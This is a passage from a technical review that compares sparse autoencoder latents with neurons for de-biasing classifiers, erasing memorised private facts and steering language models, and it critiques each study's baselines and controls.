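Gender may be an unusually easy cue to delete in this dataset. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeated the experiment but ablated only the 10 latents from the embedding SAE, which encodes each token before any layer has processed it. This gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3, close to the results for ablating all 55 latents. Much of SHIFT's effect could therefore come from deleting words like "she" from the model's input. A cue that depends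 on the meaning of a whole passage would be a harder test.

The embedding latents are not essential, though, because ablating only the others still gave a profession accuracy of about 84.

### Backgrounds and hair colour in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, made a similar comparison with images. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a caption for each class.

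One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The unwanted cue was the background. CLIP classified 68.8 per cent of the images correctly overall but only 22.4 per cent in the worst group. The other task was to classify people's gender in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the unwanted cue was blond hair. CLIP classified 92.8 per cent of these images correctly overall and 77.8 per cent in the worst group.

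Unlike Marks and colleagues, Joseph's group chose neurons and latents by the same rule and zeroed both. They selected every unit whose average activation was at least $\tau$ higher on images with the cue than on images without it. At each layer, they tried a range of values for $\tau$ and picked the one that performed best on validation images. In a strict version of the search, they looked for the highest overall and worst-group accuracy together. In a relaxed version, they favoured the worst group and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4 per cent. They used random latents as a control.

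On Waterbirds, ablating the network's own neurons changed neither overall nor worst-group accuracy at any layer, under either version. The table gives both accuracies for the standard SAE.

| Layer | Latents, strict | Latents, relaxed | Random latents, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 1 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 2 | 69.0 / 24.6 | 69.0 / 24.6 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
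| 3 | 69.5 / 24.1 | 68.9 / 34.0 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 4 | 68.9 / 23.2 | 70.2 / 27.7 | 68.8 / 22.1 |
| 5 | 69.1 / 22.7 | 70.1 / 36.6 | 68.6 / 22.4 |
| 6 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 70.0 / 33.2 | 68.6 / 22.3 |
| 7 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 70.6 / 28.7 | 68.9 / 22.4 |
| 8 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 71.3 / 24.9 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 9 | 70.2 / 22.7 | 70.2 / 22.7 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 10 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 68.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 22.4 |
| 11 | 68.8 / 22.4 | 69.1 / 23.8 | 68.8 / 22.6 |

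The strict search raised accuracy in the worst group by at most 2.2 points. The relaxed search raised it by 14.2 points at layer 5 and also slightly improved overall accuracy, but CLIP still misclassified nearly two thirds of the worst group.

The results for neurons are odd, because zeroing a meaningful set of neurons should change at least a few predictions. Most likely, no threshold met the conditions on the validation images, so the search ablated few or no neurons. If so, the experiment found no useful set of neurons but did not measure how much damage neuron ablation does.

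The neurons also appear to be coordinates of the 768-dimensional residual stream, for which mean ablation would have been a fairer test than zeroing.

On CelebA, ablating neurons did have some effect. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy at any layer, with the overall accuracy from the same ablation in brackets.

| CelebA | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.8 (92.8) | 77.8 (92.8) |
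| Neurons | 78.9 (92.8) | 80.6 (93.5) |
| Latents, best of five SAEs | 81.1 (93.6) | 86.7 (94.7) |

Latents did better than neurons, but they had more chances, because the table reports the best of five SAEs and only one set of neurons. The percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, so the strict gain of 3.3 points would be six images. The relaxed gain would be 16 images, which is harder to attribute to chance.

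Joseph and colleagues zeroed 495 of 49,152 latents to stop CLIP from being misled by words written on a picture. Accuracy on one set of such pictures rose from 66 to 72 per cent but, as a side effect, accuracy on a 100-class set of normal photographs fell by 0.7 points. They did not try this with neurons.

### Better and worse SAEs

SAE quality affects the result about as much as the choice between neurons and latents. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs for Pythia-70M on 8 million tokens of text similar to five example biographies. In SHIFT, these specialised SAEs raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0 to 88.5 and profession accuracy from 88.5 to 90.2. When the classifier was retrained, they raised worst-group accuracy only from 89.0 to 89.5.

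The comparison may be uneven. Muhamed and colleagues say they chose latents using gender labels, but their scores for the general SAEs are the same as those Marks and colleagues obtained when people chose the latents by judgement.

They also cut the general SAEs from 32,768 latents to the first 4,096, to imitate a dictionary with missing features. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6, only 7 points above the neuron result, and gender accuracy rose to 68.2. Retraining the classifier did not fix this. A researcher cannot ablate a cue that has no latent in the SAE. Fine-tuning the small SAEs brought worst-group accuracy back to 78.8.

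In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) got a better result from one SAE of a newer design than from 16 standard SAEs together. On Pythia-70M, the 16 standard SAEs raised profession accuracy from 59 to 88 per cent, and a single TopK SAE on the residual stream at layer 4 raised it to 90 per cent.

### Erasing concepts in Gemma-2 2B

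Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs, which *SAEBench* later adopted under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. Either a language model judges the latents in place of a person, or the test picks latents by their effect on a second classifier trained to detect the unwanted cue. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

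where the three accuracies belong to the classifier after ablation, the same classifier before it, and one trained directly on the wanted property. A score of 1 means that the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the cue.

On Gemma-2 2B, the biased classifier relied much more on profession than on gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task and ablated profession latents to improve accuracy on gender. The table gives the best results for any SAE, in per cent.

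| Model | Professions | Removed | Gender, before → after | Profession, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | 77 → 52 | 72 → 91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | 86 → 53 | 63 → 88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | 64 → 83 | 86 → 65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | 69 → 94 | 80 → 55 |

The ablation worked in both directions, although in Gemma-2 2B it left some of the difference between professors and nurses. That difference may involve many more features than gender does, including ones for hospitals, degrees and publications.

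A second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, measures specificity more directly. It trains a separate classifier for each of several related classes, ablates the latents most important to one classifier, and compares how much accuracy that classifier loses with how much the others lose. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly beat standard SAEs on Gemma-2 2B.

But an SAE with random weights also did relatively well when no language model checked whether the latents were interpretable. About 9,000 of its latents were active at once, far more than the model's 2,304 dimensions. With that many latents to choose from, picking the right ones can apparently produce a selective edit even if none represents a concept. Karvonen and colleagues did not include a neuron baseline, which would have shown how much of the trained SAEs' score also came from selection.

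### SHIFT on larger models

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied SHIFT to the original professor and nurse task on Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Its classifiers relied on gender, unlike the one Karvonen and colleagues trained on Gemma-2 2B. The difference may come from training settings, since Karvonen's group found that batch size changed which cue the classifier picked up.

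| Classifier | 2B: profession | 2B: gender | 2B: worst group | 9B: profession | 9B: gender | 9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 |
| Keyword similarities | 90.1 | 50.2 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 50.0 | 91.5 |
| Trained on all four groups | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 |

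Without retraining, SHIFT removed the gender cue about as well as it had on Pythia-70M but did far more damage, which gender accuracy alone does not show. By the formulas above, accuracy where the cue agrees fell from 99 per cent to about 74 on the 2B model and about 80 on the 9B model. Classifiers trained on all four groups score about 95 per cent in those cases, so the lost cue explains only a small part of the fall.

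Retraining the classifier repaired nearly all of the damage, so the ablated activations must still have contained the information about profession. The old classifier performed poorly because it no longer suited them, as in the invented example where zeroing shifted everyone's total. Such damage may not matter to someone who can retrain the classifier, but the later layers of a language model are not retrained when an experimenter ablates a latent during normal use.

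Simpler methods also did well on these models. The classifier in the fourth row uses only the similarity between a biography's activation and the activations for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "faculty". It beat unretrained SHIFT by a wide margin. In the worst group, it was 5.6 points behind retrained SHIFT on the 2B model and 1.2 points ahead on the 9B model. It needs no SAE, but someone has to know in advance which words matter to the task.

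Yin and colleagues also tried their own method of finding latents, which fits a sparse linear regression to the latents of one layer instead of estimating effects from gradients. It took 107 seconds on the 9B model, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spends judging latents. Without retraining, it had the same weakness, with worst-group accuracies of 50.5 and 69.8. They did not ablate neurons on this task, so the only neuron results on Bias in Bios are from Pythia-70M.

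## Erasing stored facts and private data

Language models memorise facts from their training data, including private ones such as email addresses. Erasing one fact without losing others is a hard test of an intervention's specificity, because the facts to keep often have the same form as the fact to remove. Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison of neurons and SAE latents on this task, using Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

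### Knowledge neurons

Their neuron baseline goes back to Dai and colleagues, who in 2022 introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for MLP neurons that strongly influence the probability of a fact's correct answer. Dai's group believed that the model stores the fact in these neurons.

Chen and colleagues use a later version of the method. Let $F(n)$ be the probability of the correct answer when one neuron has activation $n$, and let $n'$ be that neuron's activation on an input with no content. The neuron's score is

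$$(n-n')\int_0^1 F'\big(n'+\alpha(n-n')\big)\,d\alpha \;=\; F(n)-F(n').$$

The score is therefore the change in the answer's probability when this neuron alone moves from its reference value to its actual one. Neurons that score above a threshold count as knowledge neurons. Chen's group used a cruder rule for latents, keeping every latent whose activation exceeded 30 per cent of the highest on that input. Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer should have given them an advantage in the comparison.

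### Ablating facts

The first test used ordinary facts, such as the official language of Ingushetia. Chen's group zeroed the chosen units and measured the fraction by which the correct answer's probability fell.

| Units ablated | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Latents, MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Latents, residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 |
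| Knowledge neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The post-MLP latents had about 1.9 times the effect of the neurons. When Chen's group ablated units in order of activation, the first post-MLP latent alone removed about 0.6 of the probability, roughly three times as much as the first neuron. The location of the SAE also mattered, since latents after attention did slightly worse than neurons on the 2B model.

These results cover only the targeted facts, because Chen's group did not check what the ablations did to other facts. The latent ablations also replaced the activations with an SAE reconstruction, and neither version of the paper reports a run with the unedited reconstruction, so reconstruction error may account for some of the 0.85. A preliminary test with random directions removed only 0.03 to 0.05 of the probability, but it can't rule this out, because a full set of perpendicular directions reconstructs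 the activations exactly.

Another experiment is more relevant to side effects. Chen's group took the neurons and latents associated with five relations, such as a person's employer, and ran the model on sets of 2,591 facts in which the share about those relations rose from 0 to 100 per cent. The latents were nearly inactive at 0 per cent and became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were clearly active even at 0 per cent and changed little above 60 per cent.

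This should give the latents fewer side effects, but part of that advantage may come from the selection rule, which favoured latents that activated strongly on the relevant facts.

### Deleting private facts from the weights

To test erasure, Chen's group created PrivacyParaRel, a set of 1,500 invented facts split equally among phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses. Each fact has six phrasings, such as "Casey Thompson's phone number is" and a direct question. They fine-tuned the models on these facts, then tried to erase the facts by zeroing weights in the MLP's output matrix.

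Each column of that matrix is one neuron's output vector. The neuron method zeroes the column for every knowledge neuron, which is equivalent to permanently zero-ablating those neurons on all inputs.

Chen's group's method for latents, FeatureEdit (renamed FeatureErase in the published version), starts from a latent's decoder vector. It finds the coordinates whose absolute value exceeds 0.1, treats each as corresponding to a column of the output matrix, and zeroes selected weights in those columns. The group describes this as finer than deleting whole columns.

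It is unclear which weights the method zeroes. The formula uses the latent's number as the matrix row, but rows correspond to residual-stream dimensions, and latent numbers are arbitrary. Most latent numbers also have no matching row, since the 2B setup has 36,864 latents per layer and only 2,304 rows. The last formula omits the row, so taken literally it zeroes entire columns.

The two readings imply very different amounts of deletion. If a decoder vector has length 1, at most 99 of its coordinates can exceed 0.1, because the squares of all its coordinates add up to 1. One latent would therefore delete up to 99 single weights (less than 5 per cent of one column) on one reading, and up to 99 whole columns on the other.

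It is also unclear which kind of SAE the test used. Chen's group says it used post-MLP latents, whose decoder vectors lie in the residual stream and have too few coordinates to match the 9,216 columns. According to the limitations section of the published paper, the method works only with SAEs trained on MLP layers.

FeatureEdit nevertheless performs better on every measure. Reliability is the share of private questions that the edited model fails to answer, and generalisation is the same share when those questions are rephrased. Locality is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model still answers correctly.

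| Measure | 2B, FeatureEdit | 2B, neurons | 9B, FeatureEdit | 9B, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Generalisation | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Locality | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Change in perplexity (lower is better) | 0.128 | 0.366 | 0.082 | 0.234 |

Chen's group did not match the strengths of the two edits, but this matters less than usual because FeatureEdit had both a larger effect on its target and smaller side effects. Weakening FeatureEdit until it was only as reliable as the neuron edit would probably have reduced its side effects further.

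The neuron edit, however, apparently did more harm to unrelated facts than to the private facts it was supposed to erase. After the edit, the 2B model still answered 75 per cent of the rephrased private questions but only 19 per cent of the unrelated ones. General damage should have lowered both scores. The unrelated questions were not simply too hard, since the model answered 60 per cent of them after FeatureEdit. These results are strong evidence against this choice of neurons, but a better one might have done much less damage.

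There are no scores from before the erasure, so a locality of 0.60 could mean a large loss or almost none.

The comparison also confounds two differences between the methods, how they choose what to edit and how finely they edit the weights. Two more runs would have separated these differences, one deleting single weights chosen by neuron score and the other deleting whole columns chosen through latents. A table in the published paper's appendix compares the methods, but only by describing them.

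There is also a more natural way to remove a direction from the weights. If $W$ is the output matrix, deleting neuron $k$ and stopping the layer from writing along a unit direction $d$ are

$$W' = W\,(I-e_k e_k^\top) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W'=(I-d\,d^\top)\,W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The second edit changes what every neuron writes, but only along $d$. One can also combine directions and neurons. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that edits both MLP matrices along feature directions but restricts the changes to neurons that contribute strongly to the concept. These were fewer than 3 per cent of the neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of the model.

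The models learned the private facts during fine-tuning, so they may store them differently from facts learned over a long pretraining run. SAEs trained before the fine-tuning may also represent the new facts poorly.

### Leaked email addresses

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Razi and colleagues (2025) compared latents and neurons on real data. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B and Llama2-7B on the Enron emails, then used 13,200 prompts to try to extract people's addresses. Their "neurons" are hidden dimensions of the residual stream, a weaker baseline than MLP neurons.

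They ablated the units that were most active on email addresses, or subtracted a multiple of a direction associated with these addresses. Both edits were applied only at the latest token at each step of generation. They found the directions with a linear probe or a difference in averages, either among the SAE's latents or directly in the residual stream.

The table compares settings with similar leakage. Accuracy is the average over three sets of general questions, and all figures are percentages. For the latents, the "no edit" rows give results with the SAE's unedited reconstruction.

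| Model and edit | Latents: leaked | Latents: accuracy | No SAE: leaked | No SAE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, no edit | 5.15 | 58.52 | 5.15 | 58.77 |
| Gemma-2, ablate 2,000 units | 0.01 | 58.05 | 0.01 | 55.40 |
| Gemma-2, probe direction | 0.00 | 57.96 | 0.02 | 56.68 |
| Gemma-2, probe on selected units | 0.00 | 58.19 | 0.03 | 58.07 |
| Gemma-2, difference in averages | 0.00 | 56.60 | 0.00 | 57.25 |
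| Llama2, no edit | 2.92 | 65.77 | 3.11 | 65.35 |
| Llama2, ablate 750 units | 0.33 | 65.28 | 0.36 | 64.83 |
| Llama2, probe direction | 0.00 | 65.29 | 0.00 | 63.88 |
| Llama2, probe on selected units | 0.00 | 64.90 | 0.00 | 64.04 |

Editing latents usually did less damage than editing the residual stream at similar leakage, but the advantage depended on the type of edit. The largest gap, 2.65 points for ablation on Gemma-2, comes from comparing the zeroing of 2,000 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions with the zeroing of 2,000 of 65,536 latents. With the best edit for each, the gap on Gemma-2 shrinks to about a tenth of a point. When the edit used the difference in averages, the residual-stream direction did less damage than the latents.

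The accuracy test also seems insensitive. Zeroing 87 per cent of the dimensions lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, perhaps because the model could still use the unedited earlier tokens. Frikha and colleagues did not test abilities close to the target, such as writing a non-private email address.

Unlike Chen's group, they ran the reconstruction without an edit. At layer 9, where they intervened on Gemma-2, the reconstruction alone left leakage at 5.15 per cent. At layer 20, it cut leakage to 3.27 per cent, a drop that researchers without this control would have credited to the latent edit.

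### Random directions of the same size

An edit can also hide private data by disrupting the model in general. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested this on three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on synthetic medical notes. They tested 36 cases, covering three layers per model and four types of private data. For each, they chose the latent that most reduced the log-probability of the private data and subtracted twice its contribution, keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they made edits of the same length at the same tokens in random directions.

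Editing the latent substantially reduced the log-probability of the private tokens in 17 cases. In only one of these did it also move the tokens well down the model's ranking and have at least five times the effect of the random edits on both measures. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, random directions suppressed names more than the chosen latent did for all 50 people tested, as did all 20 decoder vectors that Lee and colleagues drew at random from the same SAE.

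In the three cases where general abilities were measured, accuracy on medical and general questions changed by at most one point in the case that passed, but fell by 12 to 34 points in the two that failed. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the failed edits taking effect by disrupting the model.

Lee's group did not test neurons, so its results do not show that editing neurons is any better. The group also edited one latent at a time, while Frikha's group often edited hundreds or thousands. But Frikha's group did not compare its edits with random ones of the same size, so its results do not show how much of the fall in leakage was specific to the chosen latents.

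### Better and worse choices of neurons

Later work casts doubt on knowledge neurons as a baseline. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a rerun of Dai's method on 20 prompts in a model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The method selected eight neurons for at least 16 prompts each, although the prompts were about different facts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. The paper attributes this to the neurons pushing the model towards common function words rather than storing facts. Ablating Chen's neurons did lower the answer's probability, so the problem was less severe there, but if those neurons were shared across many facts, that would explain their poor locality.

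Ranking neurons by their contribution to private tokens has a similar weakness. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) argues that this ranking cannot separate neurons specific to those tokens from neurons that represent the surrounding context. The paper proposes comparing the model with one trained on text without the private data.

Changing a single neuron can impair a model's recall of facts about one person while barely affecting its recall about another. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the MLP neuron that was most strongly and consistently active across prompts about the same person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, they multiplied the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal recall and 0 is its recall for an unfamiliar name, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed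 at 0.996.

Yona and colleagues found that for 131 of 200 well-known entities, suppressing one neuron substantially reduced recall of that entity without destabilising the model. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested. Such a neuron affects many facts about an entity at once, so suppressing it could not remove someone's phone number and keep the other facts about them.

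## Steering towards a concept or a language

Steering pushes a model towards a behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ can be a feature direction, the decoder vector of an SAE latent or the output vector of an MLP neuron. $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model. The amount of damage depends heavily on $\alpha$.

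### Why side effects grow with strength

If $v$ has length 1, steering shifts the readout of every other feature by $\alpha$ times the cosine between the two directions, just as clamping does. It also weakens features that do not overlap with $v$ at all, because each later layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, the rescaling multiplies everything that $h$ contained by

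$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\alpha^2}}$$

compared with the unsteered run. When $\alpha$ is a tenth of the length of $h$, other features lose only 0.5 per cent of their strength. When $\alpha$ equals the length of $h$, they lose 29 per cent, and at three times the length they lose 68 per cent.

The target effect is limited, since a response that is already entirely about baseball cannot become more so. In *AxBench*, a steering benchmark, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that responses followed the user's instruction steadily less well as steering strength increased, for every method they tested. At earlier layers, strong steering eventually made responses less about the intended concept too.

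Long answers add another problem, because the model reads its own steered output and can get stuck. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma-2 2B strongly with one latent at every token, and the model wrote "Since" over and over. Xie's remedy on mathematics problems was to reduce the strength with each new token $t$:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k.$$

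With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength falls to about 119 after one token and about 3 after eight. Another way to limit the damage is to intervene only on inputs about the target topic, as *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) does.

### Language-specific neurons and latents

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with MLP neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. The SAEs covered the MLP outputs of all 16 layers, with about 131,000 latents per layer.

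For each unit, they measured how often it was active in each language and scaled these frequencies to add up to 1. If $p_k$ is the scaled frequency for language $k$, the entropy

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

is 0 for a unit that is active in only one language and about 2.7 for one that is equally active in all 15. They kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, which would be about 1,300 neurons in this model. A latent had to be active on more than 10 per cent of a language's tokens and in at least 98 per cent of its examples, and less than half as often in any other language. Only 540 latents qualified. A neuron could count as specific to several languages at once, so the selection rules favoured the latents.

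To suppress a language, Andrylie's group subtracted a vector for each selected unit at every token, then measured perplexity in all 15 languages. The vector was the neuron's output vector or the latent's decoder vector, scaled by 0.2 times the unit's highest activation. Suppressing latents raised perplexity mainly in the target language, while suppressing neurons had a weaker effect that was less confined to that language. The two edits were not matched in size, but a stronger neuron edit would probably have disturbed the other languages more, so the results are reasonable evidence that these latents were more specific than these neurons.

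Adding the same vectors instead of subtracting them had little effect on perplexity in the target language but could raise it sharply in other languages, for both latents and neurons. Some of this increase is intended, since a model steered towards Japanese should become worse at predicting German.

Suppressing latents had a side effect that appeared on XWinograd, a comprehension test, but not in perplexity. In XWinograd, the model must choose which of two things a pronoun refers to, so guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows accuracy in the suppressed language and in English, where the unedited model scored 81.3 per cent.

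| Suppressed language | Own accuracy: before | All layers | Layers 3–13 | English accuracy: all layers | Layers 3–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65.1 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Japanese | 60.0 | 51.7 | 61.2 | 51.7 | 81.2 |
| Portuguese | 66.2 | 51.7 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 79.3 |
| Russian | 59.7 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 57.7 | 81.7 |
| Chinese | 63.9 | 53.0 | 63.7 | 59.2 | 80.9 |

When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed Japanese latents in every layer, English accuracy fell almost to chance, a much larger drop than in Japanese itself. Three of the other four languages showed the same pattern. Restricting the edit to layers 3–13 prevented nearly all the damage to English, but it also left accuracy in the suppressed language mostly unchanged. They tested only latents, so the results do not show whether ablating neurons would have worked better or worse.

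### Three hidden dimensions against three latents

In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) used steering to improve Gemma-3-12B-it's accuracy on non-English questions. They compared latents' average activations on 500 sentences translated into several languages and chose the three latents that differed most between the target language and the rest. They added these latents' decoder vectors, weighted by the differences, at the last token of the prompt. As a baseline, they did the same with three hidden dimensions of the residual stream. They chose the steering strength for each language on separate validation questions.

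| Task | No steering | Three hidden dimensions | Three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 45.6 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 54.8 | 55.2 | 62.6 |

On XCOPA, a test of causal reasoning, steering with the latents raised accuracy from 54.5 to 65.8 per cent, and the hidden dimensions again produced a smaller gain.

This baseline is weak even for hidden dimensions. A decoder vector can have nonzero values in every coordinate of the residual stream, so three latents can capture much more of the difference between languages than three coordinates. The obvious comparison is with the full average difference, which Wang and Koehn did not test.

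The gains also probably do not reflect better understanding. Wang and Koehn steered after the last layer, where only a final normalisation and the output matrix remain. Adding the same vector at that point mostly shifts the model's preference between the answer letters by a similar amount on every prompt. Unsteered accuracy was close to guessing on PAWS-X and XCOPA, so correcting a bias towards one letter could explain much of the improvement. On mathematics problems that required a written solution, steering raised average accuracy only from 80.5 to 81.1 per cent.

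Wang and Koehn found that steering towards a language at a poorly chosen strength could harm performance in that language. With a strength of 0.6 for every language, XNLI accuracy rose by 1.6 points on average but fell by 10.3 points in Turkish and by about 5 points each in German and Swahili. They did not test whether steering towards one language harmed performance in another.

### Latents compared with averaged directions

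AxBench compares latents with feature directions computed as a difference in averages. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They computed each concept's direction from 144 labelled examples and chose its latent using an existing automatic description that matched the concept.

A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

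$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. For each concept and method, Wu's group chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and reported the score on five others.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| Averaged direction | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
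| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

The averaged direction beat the latent at all four layers, by more at the earlier ones. But latents beat the linear probe, so a direction learned from labels is not always better than a latent.

These scores do not show that latents had larger side effects, because a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores zero, and so does nonsense about the concept. The latents may have scored lower because they did little to introduce the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the result to poor automatic descriptions, which often identify a latent with particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing the latent that best detected the concept in the labelled examples lowered the average slightly, to 0.157. AxBench has no neuron baseline.

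Jørgensen and Hansen got much better scores from latents in Gemma-2 9B by choosing them differently. They matched latents to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site that also passed a check for influence on the output. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but below prompting.

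However, this procedure keeps only concepts for which the SAE has a suitable latent, while AxBench's LoRA score came from a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler. The result shows that some latents steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind may not find a suitable latent for it.

Xie's study of formatting shows how much the choice of latent matters. Xie removed the formatting instructions from prompts and tried to make Gemma-2-9B-it follow them through steering alone. For JSON, the averaged direction succeeded in 97.6 per cent of cases, while three latents whose descriptions all mentioned JSON succeeded in 43.9, 25.6 and 0 per cent. For lowercase text, the averaged direction succeeded in 95.6 per cent of cases and two latents in 91.1 and 92.2 per cent. For uppercase text, a latent described as responding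 to rules in user agreements succeeded in 81.6 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for the averaged direction. A researcher choosing latents by their descriptions would have expected all three JSON latents to work and would probably have overlooked the uppercase one.

Formatting accuracy measures only the target effect, but Xie's mathematics experiments on the base version of Gemma-2 9B happened to reveal a side effect. GSM8K contains multi-step grade-school problems, and SVAMP contains simpler ones. Xie also tried adding a single word to the prompt without steering.

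| Intervention | GSM8K accuracy | SVAMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| Averaged direction | 53.4 | 54.5 |
| Adding the word "First" | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| One latent | 49.1 | 68.6 |
| Adding the word "to" | 48.7 | 67.5 |

The averaged direction more than doubled accuracy on the harder problems but lowered it by 10 points on the easier ones. The latent helped with both. Yet adding one word had nearly the same effects, so the difference may come from how each edit made the model begin its answer. The result is weak evidence that latents are generally more precise than averaged directions.

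AxBench and Xie compared the two kinds of direction at the same layers. This matters because latents seemed to have an advantage elsewhere, but did worse once the layers were matched.

### A model that reads French but does not write it

The edits so far mostly added a concept, but *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports an attempt to remove one. Ablating a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU accuracy intact.

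This intervention is very specific if the aim was to stop the model from writing French, because the model can still read it. That would suit a company that wants replies only in English but receives messages in French. The same result is a failure if the aim was to remove the model's knowledge of French. The paper takes this second view and calls such interventions shallow, because they change the model's tendency to produce certain outputs without changing its knowledge.

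Output language seems easy to change separately. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one latent at one layer of Gemma models switched the output from English to another language with up to 90 per cent success. A latent need not contain any vocabulary or grammar to have this effect.

There are several places where the remaining knowledge of French could be. Other latents may represent it, or earlier layers may have done the work of comprehension before the edit takes place. Some may also be in the SAE's reconstruction error, which no latent edit can reach. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) proposes reporting

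$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat h - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

as a limit on what an analysis based on latents can establish. An SAE that misses 30 per cent of an activation's squared length scores only 0.45 on this measure.

Ablating a latent while the model runs leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can turn off the ablation can restore the model's French. For methods that change the weights, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests whether the supposedly unlearned features can be restored in the activations without retraining.

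This ambiguity affects comparisons with neurons. Suppose ablating a set of neurons stopped a model from both writing and understanding French. The ablation would look less specific than intervening on the latent if the target was French output, but more thorough if the target was all knowledge of French. Experimenters therefore have to decide which abilities to target before measuring side effects. MMLU is not a sufficient measure of side effects for either target, because it does not test whether the model still writes good Italian or Spanish.

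### Predicting side effects before steering

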